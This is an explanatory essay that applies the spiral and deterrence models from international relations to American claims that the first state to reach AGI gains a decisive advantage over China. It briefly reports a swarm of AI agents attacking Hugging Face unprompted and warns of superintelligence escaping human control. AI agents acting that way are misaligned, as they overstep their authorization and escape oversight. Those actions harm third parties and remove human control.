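# The Spiral Model and the Deterrence Model Applied to Claims That AGI Is Decisive

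## The two models and the claim that AGI is decisive

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts from international relations of how a policy meant to restrain a rival can end in war. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The deterrence model describes a state that makes concessions to calm a rival, which then concludes that more demands will bring more concessions. The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted the two models in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), when the rivals that most concerned his readers were the United States and the Soviet Union.

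The argument between the spiral and deterrence models has returned over artificial intelligence and China. Some American officials and technologists believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as competent humans, will gain a lasting and decisive advantage over all others. If they are right, the United States has strong reasons to move fast and to keep China from catching up. People who apply the spiral model will worry that this policy, and even public talk in favor of it, will frighten Beijing into a race it might otherwise have declined, while those who apply the deterrence model will worry that slowing down or loosening American restrictions will encourage Beijing to push for more.

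### The spiral model

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a short handout for a course on American foreign policy, lays out both models step by step. It treats policy towards a rival as a choice between "sticks" (threats and punishment) and "carrots" (rewards and concessions).

A spiral begins with two states that disagree over something fairly small. The first punishes or threatens the second, expecting it to comply. The second takes this as a sign of hostility, and either adopts wider aims or grows more willing to fight for the aims it already had. The first decides that its punishment was too mild and punishes harder, which makes the second more belligerent still. Their rhetoric and arms build-ups can lead to war even though their original differences were minor.

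The sequence is driven by one misperception, the punishing state's belief that punishment will bring better behaviour, which is why the model treats conciliation as safer than threats. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes a slightly different spiral, with errors on both sides. Each state exaggerates the other's hostility although they could bridge their differences, and each neglects agreement because it relies on threats to prevent war. The handout's version needs only one government to be wrong, so it covers more quarrels.

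Jervis's standard case is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, and he also calls the spiral model the "World War I model". Germany built a battle fleet partly to make Britain more accommodating. Britain built more ships and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, and German leaders came to believe that enemies surrounded them. In the British Foreign Office, Eyre Crowe argued for firmness in a memorandum, and Thomas Sanderson replied that Crowe had interpreted German conduct too darkly. If Sanderson was right, British firmness increased the hostility that Crowe wanted to check. Jervis thinks historians still cannot be sure which reading was correct. He adds that Germany was a menace even if it had no plan to dominate Europe, because it was powerful, restless and paranoid.

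Spirals have different causes, and the cause affects what can stop them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates conflicts that grow out of the security dilemma from conflicts that grow out of mistakes. The security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950, is the situation in which a state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. In Van Evera's account, a state in this situation knows that its measures will alarm its neighbours, sees no other way to protect itself, and gets the hostile reply it expected. He calls this kind of spiral, in which nobody has misjudged anything, a tragedy.

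He calls the other kinds blunders. A government may threaten because it wrongly thinks that states tend to give in to threats, as Kaiser Wilhelm II did in Van Evera's reading. Or it may injure a rival without noticing, because it does not understand what the rival cares about. In 1950 American forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Washington failed to see that Beijing had a vital interest in keeping them away, and China entered the war. Van Evera reserves the name "spiral model" for the blunders. A better understanding of the rival can prevent a blunder, but it does little for two governments that already know how their measures look to each other. Scholars have attributed these blunders to psychological habits, patriotic history teaching and false beliefs about how states respond to threats.

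### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, the path to war starts with a concession. One state makes a demand, and a second state grants it in the hope of better relations. The first state believes that its threats extracted the concession, so it makes new demands and backs them with new threats. Eventually the second state decides it has conceded enough and warns that it will fight over the next demand. The first state does not believe the warning because it has seen the second state give way before. It presses its demands too far and starts a war.

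War requires two misperceptions, one by each state. First, the appeasing state expects concessions to satisfy its rival. Later, the appeased state expects its opponent to back down again, when the opponent has decided not to. If the appeased state believed the last warning, it would stop and keep what it had already gained. The handout's advice is to be unyielding toward such a rival from the start.

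Jervis calls the deterrence model the "World War II model". In the 1930s Britain and France accepted a series of German moves, up to the transfer of Czechoslovakia's German-speaking borderlands in 1938, hoping that Hitler's aims were limited. Jervis judges that the appeasers misread Hitler completely. Hitler also misread them, doubting in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight at all. In an earlier article, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis writes that by September Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight, but doubted that they would continue once Poland had fallen. In the spring of 1940 he still expected Britain to make peace.

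Yet the appeasement of Hitler fits the deterrence model less well than the model's name suggests. Jervis thinks the opponents of appeasement were also mistaken, because they did not see that only war would stop Hitler. Had Britain and France understood him, they would still have gone to war, but earlier, when the balance favoured them, and they might have won quickly. The most famous example of the deterrence model is therefore good evidence that concessions failed, but not that firmness would have kept the peace.

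The name itself misleads. "Deterrence model" does not mean deterrence in the sense familiar from nuclear strategy. A government deters a rival when it convinces the rival that the expected punishment for a move outweighs what the move would bring. Jervis splits the expected punishment into the cost that the rival thinks it would suffer and the probability that it assigns to suffering it. Deterrence holds, in other words, when

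p × C > G

where G is what the rival expects to gain, C is the cost of the punishment and p is its probability, all three as the rival sees them. Nuclear deterrence is a case in which C is enormous.

The deterrence model is a much more specific thesis, about what lowers p. It holds that a concession on one matter makes the rival doubt the conceding state's threats on every other matter. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, warns that readers often confuse this thesis with deterrence theory in general, and he lists what it adds: the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender wants only to keep what it has, reads concessions as weakness, and takes weakness on one issue as a sign of weakness on others. General deterrence theory says little about any of these points, so a person can rely on nuclear deterrence against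 China and still think that the deterrence model describes Beijing badly. Jervis's 1976 chapter used only the word "deterrence"; the word "model" came later, in the handout among other places.

### Four cases and four conditions

If each policy can either improve or worsen the rival's behaviour, four cases are possible.

| | Pressure improves the rival's behaviour | Pressure worsens it |
|---|---|---|
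| **Concession improves it** | Either policy works | Only concession works (spiral model) |
| **Concession worsens it** | Only pressure works (deterrence model) | Neither policy works |

A government can safely guess between pressure and concession if its rival is of the "either works" kind, and will be disappointed by both if its rival is of the "neither works" kind. The choice matters most in the other two cases, where the wrong policy does harm. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout suggests that these cases are common and gives several conditions that help to tell them apart.

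The most important question is whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares. An aggressor usually knows that it is one and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it can only explain a concession as weakness. But some aggressors do not know it. The handout's example is Wilhelm II's Germany, which it portrays as a neurotic state that forgot each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. Such a state sees itself as the injured party and takes punishment as an unprovoked attack, so appeasement may be safer even though the state is aggressive. Pressure is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only probing to see whether others have noticed.

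Legitimacy works in much the same way. A state that yields to a claim with no good basis sets a wider precedent than one that yields to a fair claim, and the rival will infer more weakness from it. The rival's own view of its claim also matters. A government that sincerely believes in a bad claim will resent a refusal as much as if the claim were good, so standing firm against it is more dangerous.

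When a state concedes to a strong rival, the rival is more likely to think that its threats won the concession. A weak rival has less reason to think so, which makes conceding to it less risky.

The last condition concerns whether a concession makes the rival more powerful. An apology does not, but a province with factories or a mountain pass might. Added power can change what the rival wants, because it may begin to aim at things that were once out of its reach and that it can now take. This condition does not depend on misperception. Even a rival that draws no conclusion about anybody's resolve can become more dangerous because it has more to fight with.

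### Security seekers and greedy states

Glaser thought that Jervis's two models left out some kinds of rival, and his article rebuilds them around two separate questions, whether a state is greedy and whether it feels secure. A greedy state would expand even if it felt safe. A state that Glaser calls "not-greedy", and others call a security seeker, expands or arms only because it feels unsafe. He avoids the more usual term "status quo power" because a state may be content with its borders and still start a war to protect them, so its neighbours may still have to deter it. Glaser treats both features as matters of degree, although it is simpler to speak of types.

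The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but feels secure. Neither describes a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser regards as the most important omission. A greedy state can easily become insecure. It may justify its expansion as self-defence and come to believe this, or its expansion may provoke its neighbours into an alliance against it, making it feel surrounded. Threats will frighten such a state, and concessions will encourage it to expand further. It best fits the table's "neither works" cell, at least if a government uses either policy alone.

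Glaser also argues that a policy may change which factions hold power in the rival capital. Jervis's models are mostly about learning, in which leaders see a threat or a concession and revise their opinion of the other side. But a foreign arms programme may strengthen the ministers who had always wanted a larger army without changing any minister's opinion.

These distinctions matter for telling which model fits a given rivalry, which is harder than it looks. According to Jervis, people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about the rival's intentions rather than about theory. A general who thinks the rival is greedy and a diplomat who thinks it is frightened may agree completely on how greedy and frightened states behave.

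Rising hostility doesn't prove that a conflict is a spiral either. Throughout the 1930s the United States and Japan answered each other's moves with harsher ones, until the American oil embargo of 1941 and, four months later, Pearl Harbor. Jervis denies that this was a spiral, despite the resemblance, because the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing incompatibility. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight rather than accept that dominance. Historians have had the same disagreement about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted it and that France and Britain blundered into it over something trivial, while Geoffrey Blainey replied that dominance in North America was at stake from the beginning.

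The Cold War, which prompted the 1976 chapter, is no clearer a case. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis had come to argue that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

Apparent greed does not by itself refute the spiral model, either. Suppose historians proved that Germany wanted to expand in 1914 and provoked the war on purpose. Glaser points out that a defender of the spiral model could accept all of this, because historians would also have to show that Germany's wish for war did not come from insecurity to refute the model. Likewise, proof that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI would not show whether it wants the lead for its own sake or because it fears what an American lead would bring.

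### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

The claim that AGI is decisive rests on three terms, of which AGI is the most loosely defined. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it strictly, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few say it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, and they suggest it may be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs.

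A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, lastingly and without effective resistance. An ordinary military lead falls short because rivals can resist it, form alliances against it, or catch up. Rendall and colleagues describe the result of a decisive advantage as a shift from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, "anarchy" is the usual word for a world with no authority above the states, and under hierarchy one state would be that authority.

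The argument that the first state to reach AGI would get far ahead has several steps, and a person may accept some of them without accepting the rest.

The first link is speed. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that can do AI research help build better AI systems, which do the research better still, and so on. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work coding agents do for AI developers. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and ordinary practice.

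For AGI to be decisive, the leader must also keep its lead. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, a rival a few months behind may never catch up. Some analysts think the rival would catch up anyway through espionage, because software is easier to steal than a factory.

For AGI to be decisive, the lead must also give its holder power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Superintelligent systems might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work so well that no warhead gets through. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the rival could thwart such approaches with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The rival might also strike before the leader was ready.

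Finally, the state must control the system it has built. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escapes human control might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy, leaving neither Washington nor Beijing with the advantage.

The claim that "first to AGI wins" may still be true, but it depends on a chain of separate forecasts, and those about nuclear forces and about control are the least certain. It would also be hard to establish who was first. People who cannot agree whether AGI has arrived will not agree on who reached it first, and outsiders cannot count AI capability as they can count missiles.

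### The claim in American use

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that contains one of the fullest statements of the claim that AGI is decisive. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead. He thought a healthy lead would let Washington use some of that lead to work on safety and then oversee an international regime from a position of strength.

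Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison implies that AGI would be decisive, since few people would propose such a programme if it were safe for a rival to obtain the technology a year later.

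The Trump administration adopted the language of a race. In its 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, it promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" and announced that it was pursuing "global AI dominance". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown in AI development, President Trump declared: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was leading China and all others, and would continue to do so.

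These statements do not all make the same claim. Aschenbrenner says what the winner would be able to do. The Commission assumes a great prize but does not describe it. Trump does not mention AGI in his slogan or say what winning means, and one could read it as a remark about markets. A foreign government that has to plan for the worst reading has little reason to dwell on these differences, but it will notice that American policy does not always match the words. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips, including conditional permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

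### The models applied to the claim

Under the spiral model, the claim that AGI is decisive would lead the United States and China into a race. American leaders announce that the first to reach AGI will dominate, and speed up their own programme. They regard an American lead as benign and assume that others do too. Chinese leaders take the announcement to mean that a hostile power expects to be able to disarm them soon, so they speed up as well. Americans who had doubted that China was racing take this as proof that it is. Rendall and colleagues fear something close to this. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

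In the deterrence model, the same starting point leads to a different sequence. Washington slows its laboratories or loosens its chip controls to show good faith. Beijing concludes that the Americans have lost their nerve, or that their companies need the Chinese market too badly to hold out. It keeps building and asks for more. When Washington later sets a limit, Beijing does not believe Washington will enforce it.

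The two models fit the AI case imperfectly because both concern policies that aim to change a rival's behaviour, and much of US policy on AI has another aim. Racing is an attempt to reach AGI first whatever China does, and export controls are partly a policy of denial, which keeps a capability out of a rival's hands whether or not the rival changes its policy. Evidence that China has not become more compliant therefore does not count against denial as it would against a threat. Denial can still frighten China, however, and lead it to spend more on its own chips and models. A defender of the controls has to show that they reduce China's capability by more than this alarm increases it.

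The handout's conditions also give mixed results. China is a strong state with nuclear weapons, so concessions to it are risky by the strength test. If the decisive-advantage claim is true, the test of whether a concession adds to the rival's power weighs even more clearly against concessions on AGI, because no asset would add more to its holder's power than a lead in AGI. Legitimacy, however, favors concessions. Beijing is unlikely to think that it needs anyone's permission to build advanced AI, and by the handout's reasoning it will resent a refusal as unjust even if Americans have good grounds for it. The remaining questions are whether China has aims beyond those it declares and whether its leaders see themselves as aggressors. Jervis, writing about governments whose archives historians have had decades to read, thought that intentions may be impossible to determine even after the fact.

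## The case for the deterrence model

The case against American restraint on AGI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first state to control AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Beijing will pursue AGI whatever Washington does.
3. Beijing's aims are large enough that it would use such an advantage against the United States and its allies.
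4. So if the United States slows down, it hands the prize to Beijing.

People who make this case seldom list its claims, but Aschenbrenner comes close in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", that China could still compete, and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is a useful check on the list because it reconstructs the argument in order to refute it. It identifies four assumptions: that AGI is technically feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing to AGI or probably will.

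The list above should also include timing. If AGI were thirty years away, a two-year slowdown now would give up very little, because the lead could change several times before it mattered.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that proponents mostly fear an authoritarian state imposing its rule on the world, but that any opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. The second claim assumes less than the premise that Beijing's aims are large, so a defender who relies on it does not have to prove that China is a greedy state. The drawback is that Chinese officials can argue just as well that an American advantage would threaten them.

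The list includes the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. The weaker claim, that China is racing or probably will, is enough to worry Americans, but it does not show that restraint is futile, because China might be racing only in response to the United States. Restraint is also futile only if the United States would slow down by more than the length of its lead, and the people who make the case disagree about how much slowing that lead allows.

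### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Allison

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War to support the premise of a decisive advantage. An American-led coalition routed one of the world's largest armies in about a hundred hours of ground fighting, which he attributes to a technological lead of a few decades. He reasons that if superintelligence packed a century of progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two could matter as much. He thinks China can compete because it builds power stations quickly and because American laboratories guard their secrets badly. The permanent totalitarian rule he fears would rely on machines that police a population and never refuse an order. Most of his argument concerns what China could do, and he gives less support for his forecast that Beijing will recognize the importance of AGI and make an all-out effort.

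Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The democracies would secure their supply chains, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them. Amodei hoped that the adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually find it better to give up competing and accept the same bargain. Of all these proposals, the entente is closest to Jervis's deterrence model, because Amodei expects a rival to behave better once it faces superior strength. The plan also includes an offer, but the democracies would make it after gaining superiority.

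In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei explained why he expects AI to matter so much to national power. He asked listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel-level in every field. Such a country would speed up the economy and science, and it would probably help with analysing intelligence and controlling swarms of drones.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, reports that Amodei would let the democracies slow by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argues that those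 projects would run the safety risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that if the projects escaped those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would pursue this mostly through denial, with the United States withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his estimate, in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), that such measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. Part of the lead would then be used for safety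 work. He has kept to this position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Bauschard complains that Amodei never says what kind of lead he means. China might have better robots while the United States has AI that is better at mathematics, and a country whose model scores well on a benchmark still needs minerals, factories and trained units to field drones. This objection weakens the premise of a decisive advantage more than it weakens Amodei's policy. A country can have good reason to stay ahead in a technology that would help its rival in war, even if no lead in it would be decisive.

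The work of Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, partly supports the deterrence model. He is best known for the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In 2020 he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China had become a serious rival for supremacy in AI and that Americans were underrating it, which supports the premise that Beijing is competing to win. But the danger Allison describes comes from the two states' relative positions, so it can arise even when neither has unlimited aims. In 2023 he and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, urged Washington and Beijing to start talking about limits on AI.

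### Washington in September 2026

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI development. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) reports that he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his position as a refusal to risk the American lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with him the same week.

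Trump and Amodei agree more than this exchange suggests. NDTV notes that both want to prevent China from catching up, and Amodei cited Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for the view that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. But Amodei thinks the United States can give up part of its lead to slow down, whereas Trump treats any slowdown as a step towards losing it.

Other parts of the government focused on copying. Shortly before the essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which China's commerce ministry denied. Members of Congress were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy unfairly. If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies badly want American capabilities. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese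 state is racing to AGI, because a company that copies the leader is following it.

American companies also have a commercial interest in the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their use of it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen later used it against AI safety regulation, writing that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance instead of the West. This commercial interest makes the premises' popularity in Washington poor evidence that they are true, though it does not make them false.

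### A lead that compounds

The premises are most persuasive if AI speeds up AI research, because a small head start can then become a large one. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and that capability on some scale doubles every twelve months. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable. If AI researchers speed up the work until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month gap makes the leader four times as capable. At one doubling a month it makes the leader 64 times as capable. The ratio is

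2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

and it grows although the lag has stayed at six months throughout. Capability has no natural scale, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They do explain why a defender might accept a pause in 2020 and reject one in 2027.

An advantage in computing power could lengthen the lag. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. Extra chips could not add first-rate scientists when people did all the research, but as AI systems take over more of the work, more chips mean more AI researchers and more simultaneous experiments. The same chips can also run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces.

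If AI research compounds, the handout's condition about a rival's power favours the deterrence model more than any other condition does. A state that cedes a province with factories gives up something of roughly fixed size, whereas a state that cedes its lead in AI gives its rival an asset that helps to produce more of itself.

The case against restraint on AGI supports the deterrence model's advice but not its claims about psychology, because it doesn't depend on what Beijing would conclude from an American slowdown. Chinese leaders would gain time even if they thought the slowdown was entirely sincere and thought no less of American resolve. The further claim that Beijing would read the slowdown as weakness and demand more needs its own evidence.

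It is also not certain that leads will compound. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. More efficient algorithms might offset this until they too ran into diminishing returns.

### Would China race anyway?

Defenders of the deterrence model tend to assume that Beijing would race whatever Washington did. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei simply declares that others will go ahead regardless.

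Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in 2025 that an AGI race was under way, pointing out that governments were investing little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. The evidence about Chinese aims is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races, since racing can convince the rival that it must race to avoid domination. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they think no state is ever certain of that.

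One reply is that China's ambitions are older than the American talk of AGI. In 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essays, China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But a state can want to lead in AI, for example in factories or surveillance, without trying to be the first to build AGI.

A second reply is that Chinese companies would continue even if Beijing had no such plan. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who expects AI to replace him in his own speciality. Liu wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so he has no choice but to join the arms race. The post is good evidence of the pressure on one engineer, but some of the companies he is racing are American, and a slower American industry would relieve part of that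 pressure.

The best reply is that if AGI is decisive, even a modest chance that China would go ahead alone may be too much to accept, so the case for deterrence does not require certainty that China would do so. This depends heavily on the claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage, and it leaves out the possibility that American racing makes China more likely to go ahead.

China might also keep developing AI without racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind the American ones while it spent about a decade catching up in chips and put AI to work faster in robots, drones and factories. A country with this strategy will not stop just because the United States does, though the strategy depends on having a leader to follow.

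ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. It puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind, a gap that would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. If American laboratories held back each new model for six months of safety testing, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates come from one analysis and are untested. They suggest that "whatever Washington does" is too strong even if China never stops, because China's speed depends partly on America's.

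### Whether a lead can last

If following is this easy, the first state to reach AGI may not stay ahead for long enough to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single level of capability may be decisive, and that a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Theft makes such a large gap hard to maintain. They rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a common five-level scale, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of a powerful state, and they do not expect a few months of quick fixes to raise that to four or five. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly thinks other states will by default stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they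 have to adapt and run what they steal.

Defenders answer that the United States can stop the leaks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists protection against model theft among Amodei's proposals, along with chip controls and measures against distillation. Aschenbrenner also wants the laboratories to adopt far stricter security. Neither proposal covers in much detail the period before such measures work, when most of the theft would presumably happen.

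Computing power gives them a better answer, because a thief can copy a model but not the data centres that run it. A rival with a ninth as many equally good chips can run roughly a ninth as many copies of the same model, and fewer experiments to improve it. China has ways around this limit. NDTV reports that Chinese companies rent the best American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Washington has so far not used its more punitive measures against smuggling in the region.

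The computing-power argument also weakens the claim that slowing down means handing over the prize. Parrack uses the nine-to-one advantage to argue that the United States has room to slow its laboratories, since its edge is in chips and would remain during a pause. So if that advantage is secure, a moderate slowdown does not give the prize away. If it is insecure and models leak quickly, racing may not secure the prize either.

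The case against restraint is strongest between these extremes, where the United States keeps its lead if it defends it and loses it otherwise. Amodei holds roughly this position, which supports strict chip controls and a cap on any slowdown better than it supports racing at full speed. Defenders of full speed have to argue that a lead of a few months could be decisive, which requires very fast compounding and an advantage the leader can use before its rival steals the model.

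### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, favours speed for a different reason. In her chapter of the same collection, she argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot judge one another's capabilities, intentions or red lines. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI makes such uncertainty worse because much of the progress takes place in private code and data. If states moved through this period quickly, and openly enough to follow one another's progress, they would have less time to miscalculate.

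She also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade or a sanction, and could adopt common rules for such simulations without sharing the systems. She has in mind openness only about signs such as published test results and how much computing power and electricity developers use.

Kreps relies on none of the three premises. She says nothing about Beijing wanting to dominate, and she rejects the idea that AGI is "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". Her argument starts from the security dilemma, so it could hold even if the spiral model fit China perfectly.

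Its weak point is openness. Kreps concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own could lose out, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing gives developers a reason to hide research ideas from competitors. The more firmly governments believe that AGI is decisive, the less willing they will be to show one another how close they are. Kreps's estimate of the timing matters too. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the dangerous period is already short, and hurrying would not shorten it much. Hurrying would mostly increase the danger he warns of, that competing companies and countries neglect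 safety.

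## The case for the spiral model

People who apply the spiral model think American statements about AGI help to cause China's pursuit of it, whereas the case against restraint assumes they have no effect. In their view, when American officials and executives announce that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the rest, they give Beijing a reason to race, and the accompanying export controls give it a stronger one.

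In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to turn victory into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues that it is dangerous because it could come true if Beijing starts racing in response to Americans who insist that it already is. His target is narrower than the claim that AGI would be decisive, since a person can accept that claim and still deny that China is racing towards AGI.

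*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that AI companies describe Chinese AI as a threat to America's survival because little else wins money and support from both parties. Scholars call this securitisation, in which a speaker declares an issue a matter of survival and, if the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that it could not otherwise justify. Chinese leaders also hear these claims, though they are meant for Washington. Werner reasons that if Chinese leaders accept that whoever falls behind in AI faces permanent subjugation, they will try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether.

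Werner agrees that AI is too powerful for the United States to let a rival take the lead, so someone can hold the spiral view and still believe that AGI would be decisive. But whether that belief is true affects what kind of spiral would follow. If AGI is decisive, Beijing is right to be frightened, and the conflict is what Van Evera calls a tragedy. American silence would help only until Chinese leaders worked out the danger for themselves. If AGI is not decisive, the claim frightens Beijing needlessly, and Americans could prevent some of the harm by not making it.

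### The loop, link by link

In the spiral model, an American claim that AGI is decisive leads the United States to take measures it means as defence. Beijing reads them as a bid for dominance and takes countermeasures, which Washington then reads as proof that it was right. Each of these five steps would leave different evidence.

The claim that AGI is decisive is easy to find, but the spiral depends on policymakers making it. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters who interviewed President Biden's senior officials came away thinking that the officials had planned every move to keep China from winning. President Trump's advisers are more divided. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent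 AGI a distraction that events had proved wrong. Beijing therefore hears the claim from a government that only partly believes it.

Under the spiral model, the claim that AGI is decisive should also come before Chinese racing, not in response to it. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI. So Americans did not invent the rivalry, though they may have added the idea that one side can win it.

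For the measures, one would have to show that officials meant them as protection and were motivated by belief in a decisive prize. The Biden administration's controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, partly meet this test. Transformer reports that concern about AGI was part of the motive, and that Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. But the controls came a month before ChatGPT and twenty months before Aschenbrenner's essays. The fullest public statements of this motive therefore cannot have caused the first round of controls, although they may have changed how Beijing understood the later ones.

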